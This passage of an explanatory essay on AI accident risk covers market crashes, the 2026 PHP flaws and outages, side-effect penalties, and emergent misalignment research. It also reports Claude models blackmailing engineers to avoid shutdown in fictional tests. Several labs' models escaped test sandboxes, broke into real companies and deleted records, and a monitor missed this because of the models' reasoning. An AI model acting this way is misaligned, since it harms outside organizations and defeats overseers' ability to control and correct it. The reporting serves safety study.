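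In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home near London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, in order to push prices down. They alleged that he had contributed to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Sarao pleaded guilty to this kind of manipulation in 2016. His orders may have made the market more fragile on the afternoon of the crash, but he switched his program off at about 2.40, just before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash.

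All these accounts could be partly right. The crash seems to have needed a nervous market, a big seller and trading programs reacting to each other. Testing any one program alone would probably not have revealed the danger.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs on the servers behind roughly 70 per cent of websites whose server language is known, according to *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* (Ortutay, 2026). *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the small group that maintains PHP's security as volunteers and contractors with limited time and money.

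The first signs of a serious memory problem in PHP were found in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew how to exploit it. Every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the PHP team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

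AI-assisted audits then removed the main reason for delay. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that the problem allowed an outsider to take control of a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The maintainers spent the next 71 days preparing fixes for this flaw and a related one, and privately warned large web hosts. On 20 October, shortly before the planned announcement, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online, and the maintainers released the fixes the next day.

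Many organizations shut their own sites while they installed the PHP updates. The FBI advised anyone who could not update immediately to take their sites offline. In France, several ministries, the tax portal and the weather service put up maintenance pages at the national cybersecurity agency's request, according to Yaktu's *Deux failles de PHP entraînent la mise hors ligne de nombreux sites* (2026). The foundation behind Wikipedia also took some systems offline, and some readers temporarily lost access to parts of the encyclopedia, as Alion (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊*.

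Accounts of what attackers achieved differ. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the leak, and describes mass activity soon after the fixes. Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) calls the flaws "widely exploited". But the security analyst Sanabria had seen no evidence of breaches by 26 October, and Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote four days later that the world had largely avoided mass hacking. Some of the disagreement may come from counting attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

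Whittaker credits avoiding a disaster to the quiet warnings sent to web hosts, and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. The lack of a disaster can't settle that, because a precaution that worked can look the same afterwards as one that nobody needed.

The feared harm would have been deliberate, because somebody would have had to attack the servers. The episode is still relevant to accidents because it is a small, real example of a flaw being found faster than it could be fixed. AI found a way to exploit the problem within two weeks of the start of Calif's audit, whereas people had left the repair unfinished for about two years. Even the October repair was incomplete. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the project fixed seven more critical flaws in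 November, including one left over from the first attempt.

### The outages of November 2026

Three weeks after the PHP alert, several large organizations had seemingly unrelated failures within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
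| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | Server upgrade, and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Departures across the US, for over four hours | Malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights | System outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | Software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, music and support services | Internal update |
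| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins | Technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance |

The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. A cyberattack did breach an unclassified CIA system, but that was separate from the outages.

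Officials described one indirect connection to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" properly after people installed security fixes prompted by the PHP alert, and that this had happened at the NSA. Neither the government nor the companies have given this explanation for the other six.

Whether seven outages in a week could be a coincidence depends on how common such outages normally are. If they happened independently at an average of one a week, a year would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of including a week with seven or more. At an average of three a week, the chance would be 83 per cent. Journalists also report smaller failures once a cluster is in the news, such as a sign-in problem at a hotel chain that would hardly have made headlines in another month.

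Hurried patching could make outages more common. Suppose each urgent fix has a 1 in 500 chance of taking down an important system. An organization that installs 50 a year has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such outage, and one that installs 500 has about a 63 per cent chance. Testing every fix for longer would make outages less likely but give attackers more time to exploit the flaws. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds the outages it describes more frightening because they were not attacks. That is reasonable, because catching an attacker would not prevent the next such outage.

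### What would turn an outage into a global catastrophe

All these failures fell far short of Bostrom's lower limit for civilizational devastation. Even an outage that stopped the world economy for a week would cost only about 2 per cent of a year's output if it did no lasting damage. To reach Bostrom's limit by halving output for a decade, a software failure would have to destroy equipment that takes years to replace, or stop people from restarting the systems that keep them alive.

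Such a failure would also have to reach nearly everywhere, which is more likely when everyone uses the same software. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a different system, and each system fails on one day in 100. On an average day, about ten hospitals are without a working system, and the others can take their patients. If all of them switch to one product that fails on one day in 10,000, each hospital has a hundred times fewer failures, but about once in 27 years all 1,000 fail together. Each hospital has good reason to switch, even though the worst case for the country gets much worse.

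The largest failure of this kind so far came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. But those computers made up less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, and staff could restore them, often by hand.

Many copies of one AI model would share its flaws. Copies working from different information would often make different mistakes, which offers some protection, but a single event, such as a change in a widely used data source, could still lead all of them into the same error. A copy checking another's work would miss a mistake if both had the same blind spot. AI agents can also act on each other's output, as the trading programs did, and some have already entered outside organizations' systems during tests.

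A software failure can spread too quickly for people to take part in the response. The traders' computers did most of their damage before people could have conferred about what to do, so only a safeguard built beforehand could stop them. It helped that every E-Mini trade passed through one exchange and that a falling price was an obvious sign of trouble. The actions of AI agents working for thousands of companies would not all pass through a single point, and a harmful series of them might look like ordinary business.

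The pause also worked because a market can safely stop for five seconds. A website can go offline for a day and aircraft can stay on the ground, but a power grid has to match supply to demand continuously, and a city can't go without clean water for long. A software failure would therefore do far more harm if it spread to power or water systems, especially if repair crews depended on the network that had failed. Morris's undelivered message is a minor example of that problem, and backup equipment that people can operate by hand is a defence against it.

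Every failure so far has met some limit of this kind. The worm could infect only some computers, exchanges could cancel absurd trades, and website owners could disconnect their servers. These limits are less dependable than the physical limit on burning nitrogen. A company that replaces its last manual backup or its second supplier removes a little of the protection, and usually saves money.

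## Goals and training with effects nobody intended

An AI can do damage without a bug or an attacker if its goal leaves out something people care about. A side effect is a change that an agent causes while pursuing its goal, but that the goal neither specifies nor rules out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system maximizing one quantity will often drive the things its goal leaves out to extreme values, because even a tiny gain in that quantity outweighs any loss the goal doesn't include. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

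### Two uses for the same water

Suppose a region has 100 units of water a day, and an AI divides it between cooling a data centre and irrigating farms. In either use, *x* units of water produce 10√*x* units of computing or food, so returns diminish. People value computing and food equally, but the AI's goal includes only computing. The AI starts by giving the data centre 10 units of water and keeps giving it more.

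| Water for the data centre | Computing (the AI's goal) | Food | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.6 | 94.9 | 126.5 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| 90 | 94.9 | 31.6 | 126.5 |
| 99 | 99.5 | 10.0 | 109.5 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |

People benefit at first, so anyone who stopped watching at 50 units would conclude that the goal was good. The last unit of water adds 0.5 units of computing and reduces food by 10 units, but the AI still takes it. The table probably understates the harm, because it adds computing and food together as if one could replace the other.

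Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several features of the world that compete for limited resources, and the AI's goal covers only some of them. If the AI settles on the best possible state for its goal, every feature left out of the goal ends up at its minimum. If that minimum is low enough, and gains in other features can't keep making up for a growing loss, people end up far worse off than when they started.

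The proof assumes that the goal never changes and that the AI pursues it as far as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can benefit if they revise the goal at regular intervals. In the water example, someone who saw food production falling could charge the AI about 0.71 units of computing for each unit of water, and it would stop at 50 units of water. This works only if somebody notices the side effect while it is still reversible.

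A goal can also go wrong because it includes a reward for something that should have been left out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a toy model in which an AI gets a small reward for reaching a stage that is useful only as a step towards its real goal. Suppose achieving the real goal gives a reward of 100 but takes 1,000 steps each time, an average of 0.1 per step. If the intermediate stage gives 5 per step, the AI gets the most reward by staying there forever.

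### Penalties for side effects

Well before 2025, researchers looked for ways to make an AI avoid side effects without having to list them all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the AI's reward at each step:

reward − *β* × *d*

Here *d* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and *β* sets how much that matters. With a suitable *β*, a robot crossing a room would walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time, but a robot told to make an omelette would still break the eggs.

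Choosing a good baseline was hard. If the baseline is the world as the AI first found it, the AI is penalized for changes that people make. In one simulated restaurant, such an AI took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the AI, the AI may undo its own work. One robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back to be smashed because the vase would have broken without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but it misses delayed effects unless the AI also predicts what will happen later.

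Krakovna and colleagues measured *d* by relative reachability, the average loss in the AI's ability to reach other states of the world. Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs more than breaking one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead measured how an action changed the AI's ability to pursue a set of other goals, a method called attainable utility preservation. If *Q*ᵢ is the best score the AI could expect on goal *i*, the penalty is the sum, over all these goals, of

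|*Q*ᵢ(after the action) − *Q*ᵢ(after doing nothing)|

Smashing a factory's equipment would change many of these scores, so the AI would receive a large penalty. The extra goals don't have to resemble anything people want. In small simulated worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. But the basic version failed a test in which the AI was supposed to leave its off-switch alone, because the penalty covered only effects one step ahead and the shutdown would have come later.

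These methods don't require a list of forbidden effects, but they miss any effect that the AI doesn't predict. An AI that had invented CFCs using only the chemistry known in the 1920s would have received no penalty for damaging the ozone layer. The methods must also distinguish the changes that matter from those that don't, since almost every useful action in the real world rules out some other possibility. Krakovna and colleagues did not claim to have a complete solution.

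Researchers were still developing such penalties in 2026. AI companies also give their models written rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models to minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to stay within limits on time, money and access that the user has agreed to. For example, a model that is cleaning up someone's email should offer to archive old promotions instead of deleting them. Written rules like these draw on a language model's broad knowledge of what people would object to, which the agents in the simulated worlds lacked. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules.

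*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contained a trap, such as a request to forward an email when two messages fitted the description. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. They were instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of the ambiguous tasks. Unauthorized changes were about twice as common when records were linked, as in a series of meetings.

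These figures are not accident rates, because ordinary office work contains fewer traps than the test and the test did not measure how serious the changes were. The test could catch side effects its designers had not thought of, because it checked every change made to the simulated records against a list of permitted changes. That method requires a complete record of changes, which nobody has for the real world.

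Some side effects are permanent even in tests. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as software, while working on a task in Microsoft's cloud service.

### An economy that stops growing food

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which nearly everyone dies as an unintended side effect of economic activity. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and some countries later grant them the same legal rights as people. From 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon do most of the world's producing and buying. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it. Most people can no longer afford food, and they starve.

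The market in this scenario treats food much as the AI in the water example did. It supplies buyers who have money, and people have hardly any left. They can see what is happening and protest, but the machines kill the violent protesters "as pests". So nobody intends the mass starvation, but people foresee it before it happens, and some deliberate killing helps to stop them from regaining control.

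Most of the steps in this scenario are assumptions. Many governments would have to give robots property and political power, fail to protect farmland, and let people's incomes fall below the cost of food. If robots remained property, their earnings would go to human owners, who would still need to buy food.

The scenario also assumes an enormous demand for energy. Solar farms produce very roughly 10 watts per square metre of land on average, so covering about 2 per cent of the world's cropland with them could supply all the electricity the world uses today. Covering all of it would supply more than 40 times as much. Electricity use would take over 120 years to reach that level if it grew by 3 per cent a year, but about 11 years if it doubled every two years. Food could become unaffordable in some regions long before all the cropland was covered. Unless the machine economy grew extremely fast,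 though, people would have decades to respond.

### Harm that builds up gradually

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that many smaller harms from AI could together cause a permanent collapse. Each harm would weaken society's ability to cope with the next, until society collapsed after an event it could otherwise have survived.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, insecure household devices have given criminals a way into essential systems, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust each other go to war.

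That cyberattack is deliberate, so the scenario as written is not an accident. But the argument would still hold if the trigger were accidental, such as a faulty software update that spread between connected systems.

A simple model shows how gradual harm could lead to a sudden collapse. Suppose AI destroys a fixed share of a society's original capacity to cope each year. People repair some of the damage, but a weakened society is worse at repairs, so the amount they restore each year is half the missing capacity times the share that remains. If AI destroys 12 percentage points a year, the loss settles at 40 per cent, where repairs also come to 12 points (0.5 × 40 × 0.6). Repairs can never exceed 12.5 points a year, so if AI destroys 13, society eventually loses everything. The collapse would take about 55 years, and for more than 30 of them the loss would be between 40 and 60 per cent, which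 could easily look stable.

Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on damage making repair harder, but accidents have often prompted new safeguards. The Castle Bravo test contributed to a treaty against nuclear testing in the atmosphere, and the flash crash led to new pauses in share trading. The scenario also requires several kinds of harm to worsen at the same time without any of them provoking an effective response.

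Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that the modern world is much more connected. Covid-19, for example, quickly grew from a regional health crisis into a global one. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is better evidence that disruption spreads quickly than that it lasts. Kasirzadeh also addresses the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, answering that this complexity is realistic and a reason to monitor them, but acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which signals would warn of an approaching collapse.

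### Training on insecure code

So far, the AI has had a definite goal, but developers can't write a goal directly into a language model. They train it on examples, and what it learns may go far beyond them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case of this, which they called emergent misalignment.

"Emergent Misalignment", a 2025 paper, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned several language models, that is, trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming.

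According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. This suggested that the models had learned from the apparent bad intent in the examples, not just from the flawed code. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did not find less misalignment with the educational version. In six measurements after training on insecure code, between 1.8 and 5.3 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the educational version. The uncertainties are too large to show that the educational version is worse, but these results don't support the idea that a harmless purpose prevents the effect.

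Researchers had foreseen part of the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that fine-tuning could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the new training data were harmless. Researchers had not expected fine-tuning to make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody would describe the training task, "producing insecure code", and the result, "being generally evil", in similar words.

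Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, reproduced the effect and tested other kinds of training.

| Training | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, or bad advice on subjects such as health, law or car repair | Broad misalignment |
| Correct code or good advice | No broad misalignment |
| Rewards for giving bad advice | Broad misalignment |
| Cheating on real coding tasks | More deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment |
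| 200 harmless examples after training on insecure code | Misalignment disappears |

After training on bad advice about car repair, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because subtle errors are more likely to get into training data unnoticed.

### Why would bad code make a model malicious?

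Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o by separating its internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and identified ten that strongly affected misalignment. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. On this account, the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on the bad examples made it do so more often.

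*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind treat language models too much like people. It argues that researchers should study how the training data lead a model to generalize. The two approaches may be compatible, since researchers can describe what changes inside the model and also study why the training examples change it. In November 2026 *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still called the cause contested. It also cited evidence that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially when researchers score identical answers with different judges or cut-offs.

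The effect is better established than its cause. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned four model families on insecure code and on matching secure code, and alignment scores fell in all four after the insecure training.

Misalignment may also be harder to remove than it first seemed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can make a model behave well on ordinary questions while leaving the problem in place. Misaligned answers became more frequent again when the prompt resembled a programming task. A model that passes a test after training on 200 harmless examples might therefore still fail in a setting that resembles its bad training.

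### When good behaviour carries over

Training can also have unexpectedly good effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude models. In tests using fictional scenarios, older versions sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also had the AI explain its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1 per cent.

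A very different set of examples worked equally well with only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the biggest set of direct examples. In the smaller set, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, whereas in the tests Claude itself had to decide what to do. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to match Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

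In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. By contrast, training directly on cases like the tests improved the test results but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the problem was almost solved.

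### How far training can be predicted

Both lines of research show that developers can't reliably predict the effects of training from the subject of the examples. Training on bad advice about cars affected answers about money, and training on good advice to users affected what Claude did when it acted alone. The same examples can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values because they had previously trained on different documents.

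Some prediction is possible, though. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before the model's answers did. These methods are less useful for harmful habits that nobody has thought to measure than for misbehaviour that researchers already know how to recognize.

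Rare habits are also easy to miss. *Persona-Model Collapse* judged each model on 240 answers, which is plenty to detect a habit that appears in 4 per cent of them. But if a habit appeared once in 10,000 answers, a test of that size would miss it about 98 per cent of the time. A model that gave a million answers a day would still show that habit about 100 times.

None of these experiments came close to causing a catastrophe. The researchers chose the harmful training data themselves, and the models mostly produced bad text or misbehaved in fictional situations. Blackmail would also be deliberate harm by the AI rather than an accident. An unnoticed habit could do far more damage if many copies of a model ran systems that people depend on, but the experiments didn't test that.

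## Testing in advance when the test itself could do the harm

Engineers usually find a machine's faults by running it under controlled conditions before anyone depends on it. This is much harder when the fault could be catastrophic, for four reasons.

A full-scale test can cause the disaster it was meant to rule out. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that if an atomic bomb had ignited the air, nobody would have survived to record the result. The physicists therefore had to rely on theory. A smaller test is safer, but it may be too small for the dangerous process to sustain itself. For example, ten copies of an AI model on a closed network might behave well for months, even if ten thousand copies reacting to each other's output would not.

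An AI model may also behave differently in a test, because language models can detect clues that their surroundings are artificial. The Oak Ridge experiments didn't have this problem. They were a fair guide to what a bomb would do because nitrogen nuclei fuse in the same way in an accelerator as in the open air. A long run of safe tests is also weak evidence about a much stronger system. A model that can't design a working virus will never design a dangerous one by accident, however many designs people request, but its safe record is no evidence about a later model that can design working viruses.

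### What 300 safe trials show

Suppose testers give a model 300 tasks and it does no harm in any of them. If its true rate of harm were 1 per cent per task, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. They can't rule out a rate of 0.5 per cent, which would produce the same clean record 22 per cent of the time. In general, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of safe trials, which statisticians call the rule of three.

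| Safe trials, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, so 300 variations on one question may provide little more evidence than a single trial. It also assumes that the testers notice every failure, and that the model will later run under the same conditions as in the tests. AI companies' experience in 2026 showed that the last two assumptions can easily fail.

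### How biologists proceeded without a theory

In the 1970s biologists had to decide whether to run experiments whose danger they could neither calculate nor safely test at full scale. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put this combined, or recombinant, DNA into *E. coli*. According to AI Impacts, other biologists persuaded him to stop because the altered bacteria might escape the laboratory and harm people.

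In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, asked biologists to halt certain recombinant DNA experiments. They complied, although they disagreed about the danger. The following year, scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under strict rules.

The rules matched containment to the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while the riskiest permitted ones needed laboratories behind airlocks. The rules also called for weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. The conference ruled out some experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health, a major funder, then made the rules a condition of its grants.

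This let biologists gather evidence in small steps, and officials relaxed many of the rules over the following decades as the experiments proved mostly safe. In 2007 Berg said that the scientists had "overestimated the risks", but that they had no data at the time and caution had been sensible. His judgment seems fair, because officials could easily loosen the precautions later, while an escaped pathogen would have been very hard to contain.

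The approach depended on the hazard staying contained. Bacteria don't plan an escape, and if some did get out of the laboratory, the weakened strains provided a second barrier. A funder could also enforce the rules, which helped. Astronomers disagree about sending messages into space, which might attract hostile aliens, but nobody has had the power to enforce rules on them. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that an international body should decide whether to send messages, but the academy never adopted it, and enthusiasts sent another message in 2017.

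### Why some biologists would not build mirror bacteria at all

Many experts oppose even a contained experiment with mirror bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that these bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Few natural predators could keep them in check, so they might spread widely after a single escape. The scientists recommended that nobody create them, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade.

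Containment that is good enough for most organisms may not be good enough for this one. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape each year. If 50 laboratories worked for 20 years, the chance of at least one escape would be 63 per cent. That risk might be tolerable for a weakened strain of *E. coli*, but not for an organism that could spread through the whole biosphere. Experiments in sealed flasks would also reveal little about how the bacteria would fare in soil or the sea.

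Researchers can still learn something without making the organism. They can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, much as the physicists at Oak Ridge fused a few nuclei at a time. Finding a harmless piece of an AGI to study is harder, because the abilities that matter most may appear only in the complete system.

### The tests that reached real companies

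AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems to decide how much protection to add before release. In a common exercise, the model attacks a fictional target and tries to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers turn off the safeguards that normally block attacks, because the safeguards would hide what the model can do. The test is therefore more dangerous than ordinary use if the model can get out of the test network.

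In four such incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and had not told them which systems were off limits. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the machines connected to the internet. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

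| Model | Harm done | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside organizations' systems | Had tried to abort the task but was unable to |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company and deleted records | Recognized the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
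| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped after realizing that the company was real |

The harm was small, but Anthropic took months to find it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and within a day found three of the incidents, the earliest from April. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic did not find the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January, until August.

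Six of the 141,006 runs had done harm, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked 300 runs at random, it would have missed all six about 99 per cent of the time. It would have had to check about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Anthropic began its review because of an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Several OpenAI models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also broken into another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three.

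Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a different problem at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorized actions. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, made an initial check of its own tests and found no evidence of such break-ins.

The escape at OpenAI also shows a weakness in copying the Asilomar rules. Testers would have to choose containment strong enough for a model's hacking ability before running the test that measures that ability.

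### Was it an accident?

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. The models had been told that nothing they could reach was real, so they arguably had good reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. On this view, the break-ins were close to what Shah and colleagues call mistakes, because the models mostly did not know they were causing real harm.

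By September Anthropic had changed its mind and called the models' behaviour misaligned. It had previously placed too much weight on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between copies and no goal beyond the assigned task.

Its researchers reached this judgement partly by rerunning the models from points in the original records with small changes. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. So the model was able to interpret the evidence correctly, but something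 about pursuing the task had distorted its interpretation.

In July Anthropic had noted that its newest model, the internal one, stopped by itself after realizing that its target was real. When the researchers reran that model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5 per cent of the time. It may have stopped the first time by luck, and nobody could have known this from a single run.

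Neither the companies nor the models were trying to harm outsiders, so for the people involved these incidents were accidents. How they are classified affects the remedy. Disconnecting the network cable would have prevented all four, but it would not make a reckless model safe where it needs internet access.

### Why earlier tests gave no warning

Anthropic had tested all of its released models for misbehaviour without finding a problem this severe. None of the tests had included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and that could not be solved within the permitted area. After the incidents, the company built simulated exercises of that kind. In one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs.

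Other simulations gave very different rates for the same models.

| Model | Severe harm in an impossible hacking exercise | Attempts to leave a test environment during other technical work | Attack in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

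Someone who ran only the last test would have found nothing wrong with any of these models, and running only the second would have made Mythos 5.1 look almost perfectly restrained. The high figures don't predict accident rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in real use. If they are rare, a test of a few hundred ordinary tasks would probably miss them.

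These models behaved worse when they suspected a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave better. In the simulated hacking exercise, the newer models did severe harm only after stating that their surroundings were fake. They were right, which makes the results hard to interpret, because a tester can't tell whether a model that attacks a simulated company would also attack a real one. The original incidents also showed that a model can mistake a real company for part of a simulation.

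One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which uses another Claude model to review records afterwards, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of them. But Anthropic's newer monitors, which can stop a model while it is working, reliably caught this behaviour, and the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic tested them on.

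An earlier decision shows how a small warning can look like ordinary variation. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the practice was a mistake.

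### Raising ability in stages

One remedy is to increase AI's abilities in steps and require stronger safeguards before each one. At the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, Anthropic described an early version of this approach, which required it to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. It expected the fourth level to require a positive argument that the model was safe, based on a detailed understanding of its inner workings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds similar thresholds in a dozen companies' policies, along with conditions for halting deployment.

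*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a shared version that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, proposed in November 2026. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next limit. Altman and Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

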